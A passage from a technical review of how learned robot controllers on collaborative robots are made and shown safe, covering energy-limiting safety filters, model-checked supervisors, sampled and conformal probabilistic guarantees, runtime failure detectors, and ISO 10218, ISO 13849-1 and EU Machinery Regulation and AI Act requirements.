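The table allows a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy of a blunt part because the limits come from different sources. The blunt values are from a safety standard whose limits roughly match the onset of pain, while the others are from laboratory studies of skin damage. A contact below the wedge limit may therefore still hurt. The values for sharp shapes also depend on the assumption that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws used in the experiments. Römer and colleagues use lower limits for a hand than any in this table. If a limit is too high, the robot can injure someone even when the filter works as designed.

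SARA shield kept contacts within the chosen limits in laboratory tests. Thumm and colleagues converted the energy limits for sharp shapes into forces with the formula F = √(2KT), where K is the stiffness of the body part and T is the energy. They made 100 force measurements with a certified device, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part into the filter by hand, so these tests did not include tracking a person.

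In another 145 collisions, the arm hit a pendulum, and the energy of the pendulum's swing stayed below the limit every time. This is weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because if the arm behaves like a free mass of 4.3 kg, a 1.1 kg pendulum receives only about two thirds of its energy, even in a perfectly elastic collision. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, and the researchers suspect that the collisions were not elastic.

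The induction ends with the arm at rest, so rest has to be safe. It is safe in an empty part of the workspace, but an arm can also come to rest while pressing someone's hand against a table. Its kinetic energy is then zero, yet a controller with a stiffness of 800 N/m and a target 3 cm beyond the hand keeps pressing with 24 N. SARA shield limits only the first impact and needs an additional reaction to release a clamped person. In the experiments, a force sensor triggered that reaction within 100 milliseconds. Stopping can also be dangerous during feeding, because a fork left in someone's mouth can injure them if they turn their head. Engineers have to check each task for such cases and, where stopping is dangerous, verify a different fallback motion, such as a retreat.

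### Harm and failures outside the proof

The proof does not cover task success. A robot that never moves passes every check, and the filtered feeding policy failed in 37% of its runs.

It also covers only the impact of a moving arm on a person, so it does not rule out burns, dropped parts or a fingertip squeezed in the gripper.

The filter protects people from a sharp object only if it uses the energy limit for that object. If the robot picks up a knife while the filter still uses the limit for a blunt gripper, the limit for a clamped hand stays at 0.49 J when it should drop to 0.02 J. The filter then allows almost 25 times too much energy and about five times too much speed. A robot running a diffusion policy can pick up anything on the table, so someone has to restrict the objects within its reach or use the limit for the sharpest one.

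### Predictive filters, barrier filters and RAIL

A predictive safety filter searches for a fallback instead of always braking along the path. At each step, it solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u(0) − u_policy‖ subject to x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), x(i) ∈ S, x(N) ∈ S_end.

A predictive safety filter looks for the command u(0) closest to the policy's that still leaves the robot a safe N-step plan ending in S_end, a set in which the robot can remain safely. To guarantee safety on a real arm, the constraints must also allow for disturbances and the person's movement. The filter may find a way past an obstacle that would make PACS stop the robot. But many times a second it has to solve an optimization problem that is usually non-convex, whereas PACS only checks one given motion. It can also push the arm off its path, which affects the policy in the same way as a barrier filter does.

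A barrier filter solves a smaller problem that covers only the next command. The hard part is finding a barrier function that always leaves the robot an allowed command. If the function requires the arm to stay at least 30 cm from a person at all times, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the arm eventually has to retreat at 1.6 m/s, which it can't do for long. A stopping filter avoids this problem because it allows a person to touch a stationary arm.

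RAIL (reachability-aided imitation learning), which Jung and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to PACS. It also backs up a learned policy with a verified stop, but this stop only has to be close to the planned motion. Römer and colleagues report that methods like RAIL have so far handled only static constraints, and that RAIL noticeably lowered task success.

### Supervisors from model checking

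All these filters control what the arm does in the next fraction of a second. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, address the slower decision of when a whole workcell should change its operating mode. They modelled a cell at a British manufacturer in which an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder share the work. Their supervisor can stop the machines, switch the robot to a safer mode, tell the operator to leave and later resume production.

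The cell is modeled as a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and in which some steps are choices and others happen with given probabilities. In one example, the operator enters the cell with a probability of 10% despite knowing the machines are running. The range finder misses this 5% of the time, and an undetected hazard leads to an accident with a probability of 20%. Together, these probabilities give one such accident per 1,000 opportunities. A model checker explores all the states, selects a supervisor that does best on criteria such as productivity or nuisance to the operator, and checks properties such as "the probability of avoiding an accident is above p".

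Supervisors selected for productivity were worse at avoiding accidents than those selected for effective use of the safety functions. The latter often avoided every accident in the model, partly because the model then lets the supervisor act before the operator does.

This proof depends on a very coarse model, in which the operator is at one of four locations and the range finder reports "far", "near" or "close". The proof can show that the supervisor reacts to every hazard it detects, but not that a particular arm stops before it reaches a particular hand. Gleirscher and Calinescu's later guidance, *Verification of deciding requirements*, assumes dependable sensors, actuators that carry out a stop within milliseconds and no "outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". It also notes that the model has to be highly abstract to remain small enough to check. Such a supervisor could choose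 the mode, while a filter like PACS enforces that mode's limits on the arm.

### Symbolic control of learned motions

Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, present a supervisor whose fallback is to take another route to the goal. The learned part is a function that gives the tool's desired velocity at each position. The supervisor divides the tool's possible positions and velocities into a grid and computes, for each cell and each of a finite set of accelerations, every cell the tool could be in after one control step. It does not analyse the learned function.

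The computation then works backwards from the goal, starting with the goal cells as the winning set. It keeps adding safe cells from which some acceleration leads only to cells already in the set, until it finds no more. From any cell in the final set, the robot can reach the goal without a collision. At run time, the supervisor accepts the ordinary controller's acceleration if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning set. Otherwise it picks a stored acceleration that keeps the tool as close as possible to the learned path.

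Kumar and colleagues compared it with a filter based on Lyapunov and barrier functions in 300 simulated trials, most of them with fixed obstacles:

| Measure | Symbolic supervisor | Lyapunov and barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal within the rules | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Collided | 0% | 18% |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.3% |
| Returned to the learned path | 93.3% | 53.3% |

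The other filter ran with its published settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The supervisor's failures came mainly from running out of time and joint limits.

The main weakness is that the grid covers only the tool's position and velocity. With 20 divisions in each of these six dimensions, it has 64 million cells. A grid over the angles and velocities of seven joints would be far too large, as with the splitting of input ranges described earlier. Because the grid leaves out the joints, the supervisor cannot detect that a safe route for the tool may bend a joint too far, and the safe set does not account for an elbow swinging into someone's shoulder. Kumar and colleagues plan to extend the method to joint space by splitting the problem into smaller parts.

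The supervisor also ran on a real Franka FR3, which recovered when pushed by hand and avoided a moving obstacle. The obstacle was virtual, so the test did not involve sensing a person. The guarantee holds only if the surroundings change no faster than the supervisor updates. The program requested a new grid solution every 400 milliseconds, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in that time. If the computation finds no winning set, the robot may execute the ordinary controller's command without a guarantee. A verified stop would be a better default for work beside people.

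## Probabilistic guarantees computed from sampled runs

A safety filter leaves the policy behind it unverified, but an engineer can still run the complete robot many times, count the failures and calculate the probability of failure with a stated confidence. This requires no equations for the network, the contact forces or the person, because the calculation treats the whole closed loop as a black box and uses only one result from each run.

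### The zero-failure bound

If a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails 10% of the time has only a 4.2% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, so 30 successes in a row are good evidence against a failure rate that high. They are poor evidence against a rate of 1%, because a robot with that rate would complete all 30 runs 74% of the time.

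The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean series has a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n the limit is about 3/n, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. At 25 seconds per run, 2,995 runs take about 21 hours. A limit of one in a million would take about 2.4 years of continuous running.

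The formula assumes that the engineer fixes n in advance and counts every run. One failure in 299 runs raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If the engineer repairs the robot after that failure, the earlier successes no longer count, because the repair changed the robot.

*Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) uses a more general version that works with any score. If the lowest score in N runs is r*, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run scores at least r* with probability at least 1 − ε. If the tool never came closer than 12 cm to a hand in 299 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new run has at least a 99% chance of keeping that distance.

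Benton and colleagues apply the bound to behaviours that a language model assembles from ready-made motions. They count a run as successful if it finishes and every motion ends in its intended set of states, so a robot that swept across someone's arm on the way to the right end state would pass. They also draw starting situations uniformly, so the guaranteed success rate is a share of all possible situations, not of those that occur at work. If a hand lies in the robot's path in 0.5% of possible situations but during 20% of working time, the robot could fail every time a hand is there and still meet a 99% guarantee.

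### Statistical model checking

Instead of exploring every execution of a model, statistical model checking samples executions, tests each one against a formal requirement and bounds the probability of a violation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build such a test into training:

1. Start with a region of states in which a linear controller has a Lyapunov proof, based on a linear model.
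2. Train a neural controller on sampled scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. Test the controller on new scenarios. If any violates a limit or scores too low, add it to the training set, retrain and restart the test from zero.
4. After a pass, enlarge the region along one axis and repeat. If no controller passes, return to the last verified one and try another axis.

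To pass the test, a controller must be shown, with 99% confidence, to violate the requirement in at most 1% of scenarios. The zero-failure formula gives 459 runs without a violation. The confidence applies to each test separately, so if 50 unsafe controllers were tested, the chance that at least one would pass could reach about 40%. Testing the final controller once more on fresh scenarios would remove this problem.

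The method produced verified regions with 6.14 times the volume of the starting region for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times for a quadrotor. Both correspond to an average widening of about 57% per axis, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. In the enlarged regions, four reinforcement-learning controllers violated limits in 7 to 20% of the cart scenarios and 15 to 54% of the quadrotor scenarios, although their training had converged.

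The guarantee covers only the simulator used to compute it. Curcio and colleagues also tried the controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the test in the small starting region. One could not stabilise the cart when deployed. Neither of the two quadrotor controllers completed its course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The final controllers worked on the physical machines, even in the wind of a strong fan. The linear quadrotor controller failed in that wind despite its mathematical certificate, so a proof based on a simplified model may also fail to hold on the physical machine.

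### Designing and testing on the same samples

Curcio and colleagues need new scenarios for every test because training has already adapted the controller to the old ones. The scenario approach, a method from control theory, lets engineers use the same samples for design and guarantee, but requires more of them. They choose the best design that satisfies the constraints in all N samples. For convex problems with d adjustable parameters, Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the probability of ending up with a design that violates the constraints more often than ε is at most

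Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

With one parameter, this is (1 − ε)^N, the same as the zero-failure bound. Limiting violations to 1% with 95% confidence then takes 299 samples, compared with about 1,570 for ten parameters. The theorem is of little use for a neural controller because the controller has thousands of weights and its training problem is non-convex. It may suit a few settings around the network, such as a speed cap or a separation distance.

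### Computing the probability instead of estimating it

A sampled failure rate is an average over starting states, so it can be low even when a few of those states are very dangerous. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues compute an upper bound on the probability of failure from each starting state. Their networks advise an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and nine possible outputs, such as "do not climb".

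They divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give within each cell. The motion of the aircraft is random. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability, and their own aircraft responds late and sometimes in the wrong direction. Working backwards from a near-collision, they compute

P(cell) = max over possible advisories of Σ pᵢ · (highest P in any cell that outcome i can reach),

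where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Since the formula always takes the worst advisory and the worst reachable cell, it never underestimates the risk in the model.

Suppose the person working with a cobot keeps still with a probability of 90% and reaches in with a probability of 10%. If the robot moves slowly, the worst reachable cells in these two cases have bounds of 1% and 20%, so the bound for slow motion is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If fast motion has a bound of 8% and the verifier cannot rule out that the network commands it somewhere in the cell, the whole cell gets the 8% bound.

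These worst-case choices can make the bound useless. In a simplified problem with 340,000 cells, the bound was 100%. Splitting the critical cells until there were 12 million cells reduced it to 2.7%. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 6.05% from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

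This guarantee has no confidence level because it isn't computed from sampled runs, but it depends on the assumed probabilities. For a cobot, someone would have to supply the probability of each movement a person might make. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale well to images.

### Conformal prediction

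Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out runs into an error margin with a stated coverage probability. Suppose a network predicts the smallest distance between the tool and a person's hand during a run. In nine runs that were not part of its training, the errors were:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (cm) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |

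For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A miss rate of 20% gives rank 8 and a margin of 5.4 cm. A miss rate of 10% gives rank 9 and a margin of 8.9 cm. A miss rate of 5% would need a tenth error, which doesn't exist.

The rule works because a tenth run is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its error exceeds 8.9 cm only if it is the largest of the ten, which has a probability of 1 in 10. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but a poor predictor produces a wide margin.

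Wan and colleagues describe monitors that apply this correction to the Signal Temporal Logic score of a predicted motion. Suppose the tool must stay at least 10 cm from the hand and the network predicts a distance of 17 cm. With a margin of 5.4 cm, the distance is at least 11.6 cm, so the monitor raises no alarm. With a margin of 8.9 cm, the distance could be as little as 8.1 cm, so it raises one.

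Without further assumptions, n runs cannot support a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Thirty runs give 3.2% at best, and 0.1% takes 999 runs. The zero-failure bound for the same 30 runs is higher, at 9.5%, because the 3.2% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. Some of those sets contain only easy runs, and the 9.5% allows for that with 95% confidence. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of 0.1% therefore needs 2,995 runs.

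### When new runs are different

These sampling guarantees assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is hard to ensure when people are involved. Suppose a robot fails in 0.5% of runs beside a cautious newcomer, but in 10% of runs when someone reaches in early. An engineer who tests it only with cautious newcomers will measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. If workers later grow confident and reach in early in a fifth of runs, the rate rises to 2.4%. People also react to the robot, so a faster policy or a new monitor can make them behave differently from how they did in the sampled runs. Nath and colleagues note that data from feedback-controlled systems often violates exchangeability.

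Counting time steps as separate tests gives a misleadingly low upper limit. Thirty runs of the block-sorting task contain about 3,810 action chunks, for which the zero-failure formula would give a limit of 0.08% per chunk. But successive chunks are not independent, because they involve the same person, posture and lighting. Whole runs may not be independent either. If failure depends entirely on who is standing beside the robot, 30 runs with three people count as only three independent tests, and the upper limit is 63%.

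An updated policy is a different black box, so runs sampled before the update no longer count and sampling must start again. A controller that changes its weights while running can still be tested if it starts every run with the same weights, because the adaptation is then part of the run. If it carries its weights over to the next run, each run tests a slightly different controller.

As with the per-plan bounds for sampling controllers, small risks per time step add up. If the miss rate is 0.1% per chunk, up to 12.7% of 127-chunk tasks can contain a miss. Calibrating on the largest error in each run gives a guarantee for the whole run but requires a wider margin. Even then, a robot that does 1,000 runs a day with a miss rate of 0.1% per run can miss about once a day.

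### Adaptive and distribution-robust methods

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin during use. After each prediction it updates the working miss rate α_t by

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target, γ a small step size and miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.95 percentage points and widens the margin, while each correct prediction raises α_t by 0.05 points. One miss and 19 correct predictions balance exactly.

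This keeps the average miss rate near 5% even if people change their behaviour, but Nath and colleagues point out that a long-run average is a weaker guarantee. If a hand comes close at one step in every twenty, all the misses could happen at those steps. The method also corrects itself only after a miss, which is acceptable for a wrong position estimate but not for an injury.

Distribution-robust methods widen the margin in advance to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. Suppose the engineer assumes that no event becomes more than two percentage points more likely. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the engineer must then calibrate for 3%, which takes at least 33 runs instead of 19. If the assumed shift is five points or more, no finite margin can guarantee the 5% rate. The engineer has to choose the size of the shift and cannot tell from the calibration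 runs how much people will change later.

### A failure detector for generative policies

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for an alarm. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed FIPER, a detector for diffusion and flow-matching policies that learns only from successful runs. It combines two scores:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** A small network learns to imitate a fixed random network on camera data from successful runs. On unfamiliar data, their outputs differ more.
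- **Uncertain actions.** FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation, sorts the predicted tool positions into bins and computes their entropy. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, all within two bins, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 bins, it is 4 bits.

Entropy suits these policies better than variance, which would be high even when the policy faces a clear choice between left and right. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

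The tests covered three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs each, and two on real robots, with ten each. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) | Theorem applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |
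| Band around the average score | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |

The threshold with the best detection rate has no guarantee. For the other thresholds, the theorem bounds false alarms but not missed failures, because bounding those would require examples of failures.

Even the thresholds covered by the theorem produced false-alarm rates above 10%, the highest target. The test conditions could explain this. The theorem applies to runs like those used for calibration, but 70% of the simulated test runs and all 40 real-robot runs involved deliberate changes, such as different block sizes. With ten calibration runs, the theorem also cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%. The novelty score was trained on the calibration runs, although the theorem strictly requires separate runs for training and calibration.

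Raising an alarm when either score is too high detected 93 to 100% of failures but also flagged 57 to 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest this version for cases where failures could endanger people. On a production line, so many interruptions would probably lead someone to switch the alarm off.

### From an alarm to a safe stop

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model of how camera images normally change after a surgical robot's commands. An alarm sounds when the real images fit the model poorly. With the wrist camera, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs, though a detector with few false alarms can still be too slow. The researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures themselves, so the detection rate might differ for the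 mix of failures that occurs in practice.

The alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. In that time a tool moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 25 cm. That delay may be short enough to call for help with a dropped needle, but it is too long to prevent a collision with something 10 cm away. Wan and colleagues say a monitor must request help early enough to avoid failure, but selectively enough to limit human effort.

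When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of its runs and a detector has the 72% detection rate and 16% false-alarm rate from the table. In 1,000 runs, it would miss 14 of the 50 failures and raise 36 correct alarms and 152 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

These failures are also task failures, such as a block in the wrong place. A detector calibrated on successful runs may treat a motion that hits someone as normal if those runs included similar motions. Calibration runs therefore need a separate check for safety violations.

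An alarm also helps only if the robot responds to it. A detector can trigger the verified stop of a safety filter such as PACS, for instance when the robot has picked up the wrong object. The filter must still check every motion independently of the detector, so that it can stop the arm in time if the alarm comes late or not at all.

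## What safety standards and machinery law require

Before a cobot starts work in a factory, its manufacturer and the company that installs it must show that it is safe. In the European Union, the law sets the requirements, and technical standards describe accepted ways of meeting them. Together, the law and the standards require a risk assessment, but not a mathematical proof, and the functions that protect people must have a failure rate too low to measure by watching the robot work.

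### ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. New editions of its two parts appeared on 5 February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application and its workcell, which are usually the responsibility of an integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job.

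Engineers used to take the rules for robots working beside people from a separate document, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report and IBF Solutions both describe its content as now part of ISO 10218. However, ISO (2025) still presents the specification as a complement to Part 2 of ISO 10218, and ANSI sells it in a package with the 2025 editions. For a new workcell, the 2025 editions are the place to start.

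Whether an arm can safely touch someone depends on what it is holding and where it is moving, so no robot is safe for collaboration in itself. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, explains that Part 2 now explicitly covers the parts, the intended use and the safeguarding, which the 2011 edition only implied. An integrator can assess a cell in which the arm moves one type of bracket between two trays, but there is no fixed list of parts to assess if a generative policy lets the arm pick up anything within reach.

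ISO also excludes some settings from Part 2, including workplaces that the public or non-working adults can access. A robot that feeds someone at home, as in Römer and colleagues' fork experiment, would need a different standard.

### Performance levels

A safety function is a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. One example is stopping the arm before a hand can reach it. This function includes the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the brakes, and a failure is dangerous if the arm would keep moving when it should stop.

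ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from a to e by their average rate of dangerous failures. The last column below gives how long one robot would have to run without such a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the grade's upper limit.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
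| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required performance level d by default. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition usually requires only level b for a new class of very weak robots and keeps the higher requirements for all others, which should be the vast majority.

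The times follow from the zero-failure bound, with hours in place of runs. At a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ.

For level d, λ is one per million hours, so T is about 3 million hours, or 342 robot-years. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, T rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A manufacturer with 1,000 robots running day and night would collect 3 million hours in about four months, but those hours count only if the software stays the same. A manufacturer that retrained its policy every month would need about 4,100 robots to finish the test before the next update. Hours without an accident can also include dangerous failures. If a sensor stops working on Monday and nobody comes near the arm until Thursday, the function has failed for three days without any visible sign.

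### How engineers reach level d without waiting

ISO 13849-1 uses a calculation in place of 342 years of testing. An engineer combines each component's failure rate with the structure of the circuit, the share of faults that automatic tests detect, and the precautions against faults that disable several parts at once.

Suppose a stopping circuit fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. Its failure rate λ is then 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level c. The engineer adds a second, independent circuit that can also stop the arm, and a daily test that finds any dead circuit and keeps the robot off until someone repairs the circuit. Protection is now lost only if both circuits fail on the same day, which happens at a rate of roughly λ² × 24 hours, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

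Shared causes, such as a voltage surge that destroys both circuits, matter far more. If 2% of failures affect both circuits at once, the combined rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still well below the limit for level d. If half of them do, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the limit despite the second circuit.

None of this transfers easily to a neural network. A manufacturer can measure how quickly a relay wears out by testing thousands of identical relays, but a network's weights do not wear out. A network fails on certain inputs, and it fails on them every time. Its failures per hour therefore depend on how often those inputs occur in a particular workplace, so a component catalogue cannot list the rate.

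Duplication also helps less with neural networks than with conventional hardware. Two copies of the same network make the same mistakes, and even two networks with different designs may both misread an unusual glove if neither saw one in training. Automatic tests are also harder to devise, because a wrong position estimate looks just like a right one, whereas a test pulse reveals a stuck relay.

Ordinary software, like a neural network, does not wear out, so engineers control how it is developed. They specify what each part must do, review the code against that specification and test each branch. A neural network has no line of code for "recognise a hand in a glove" that a reviewer could check. Processing a single image runs nearly all the code, so a test can cover every line and show almost nothing about how the network behaves.

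### Certifying the monitor instead

Designers usually keep the learned controller outside the safety function. The controller generates motions, but a conventional monitor can stop the arm, so only the monitor and its sensors and brakes have to reach the required level. If the controller fails ten times an hour, this disrupts production but does not count as a dangerous failure.

A proof like the one for Römer and colleagues' filter covers only part of what a performance level requires. It shows that the algorithm makes the right decision if its inputs are right and the computer executes it correctly. The hardware must also keep working or, if it fails, stop the arm. If the algorithm ran on a single desktop computer that also runs the policy, the proof would not bring it to level d.

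The separation fails most seriously when a learned component also perceives the person. Suppose people reach into the robot's workspace ten times an hour and a camera network misses one reach in 100,000. That is one miss every 10,000 hours, 100 times the level d limit of one per million hours. The calculation in ISO 13849-1 counts hardware faults, so it would not include these misses, but the arm would be just as dangerous. Getting below the limit would mean missing fewer than one reach in 10 million, and showing this by testing would take 30 million independent reaches without a miss.

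Conventional sensors avoid the problem but provide less detail. A safety laser scanner detects any object of a given size in a flat zone, whatever it looks like. But a scanner that detects only legs cannot locate the hands, so the integrator has to add roughly an arm's length to the stopping distance. A filter that applies a different energy limit to each body part needs much more detail, which today usually comes from a neural network or from markers on the person's body. Without it, the robot would lose much of the working time that Thumm and colleagues' filter preserved.

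The separation also fails if the policy can change the assumptions built into the monitor. If a network identifies which tool the robot is holding, and the monitor uses that output to set an energy limit, the network is part of the safety function. The same is true if the network selects between contact and no-contact mode.

### Guidance on AI in functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such protective functions. The field's main guidance document on AI so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned person detector falls under the first use, and a diffusion policy with a monitor that can stop the robot falls under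 the second.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but other known methods can fill the gap. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for the third. Earlier results suggest that a cobot controller with a few dozen neurons and a proof covering its whole input range could arguably belong to the second class, whereas a camera-based policy with millions of weights looks much more like the third.

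TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for a product to meet. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain requirements and entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for it keeps the same three uses, including conventional functions that guard a system that uses AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its content could still change.

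### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January because the regulation was first published with miscalculated dates, which a corrigendum fixed a few days later, as IBF Solutions explains.

Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* notes that an independent body must assess six categories. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the independent assessment covers the built-in system but not the rest of the robot.

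The Regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning after its sale clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a network with frozen weights does. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that it does, because its unpredictability comes from training and remains when training stops. The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrower reading, since it requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise over the machine's life as "an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve. The blog post does not settle the question, and a manufacturer that chooses the narrower reading risks selling a product without a compulsory assessment.

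For cobots, the categories work out roughly as follows:

| Design | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, conventional monitor and sensors | No compulsory independent assessment because of the policy |
| Learned person detector that keeps learning | Compulsory independent assessment |
| Learned person detector with frozen weights | Compulsory on the broad reading; on the narrow one, self-assessment only if harmonised standards cover the device |

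(Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law.)

Every machine must also meet the essential requirements in the Regulation's Annex III, whoever assesses it. Several of them apply directly to the controllers described earlier:

- A machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if this could create a hazard. A stiffness that a network sets many times a second is such a parameter.
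- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
- A self-evolving machine with some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Its control system must also allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and these data must remain stored for a year after collection.
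- Nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.

Formal verification can express the movement-space rule as an "always" requirement, and conventional position limits can enforce it whatever policy the robot runs. A task space is harder to define. For example, a robot that picks up a colleague's phone instead of a block has stayed within its movement space but gone outside its task.

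Annex III also allows a machine to fall short of an objective if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet, but the machine must come as close as possible. This can allow learned components that nobody can fully verify, provided the manufacturer can show that nothing better was available.

An update after sale can restart the process. Fine-tuning by a customer counts as a substantial modification under the law if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety control system. The customer then takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

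### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules. With effect from 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex for which most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a machine manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

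The requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation, because the Commission must add rules to its Annex III that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, along with quality management and incident reporting. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission takes until then, the new Machinery Regulation will apply to cobots for a little over 18 months without these rules. In the meantime, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once they exist, to show that a high-risk system conforms.

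The new rules will cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also changed which systems count as high-risk. An AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its provider intended it only for automation. Systems used solely for automation or performance, with no bearing on safety, are excluded. The monitor is therefore legally important, because a faulty motion policy can injure someone if the robot has no monitor. If the monitor is effective, the manufacturer can argue that a faulty policy only stops production, though that argument is no stronger than the monitor. To be high-risk, a system must also be part of a product that needs an independent assessment, so a cobot with a learned policy and a conventional monitor may well fall outside the category.

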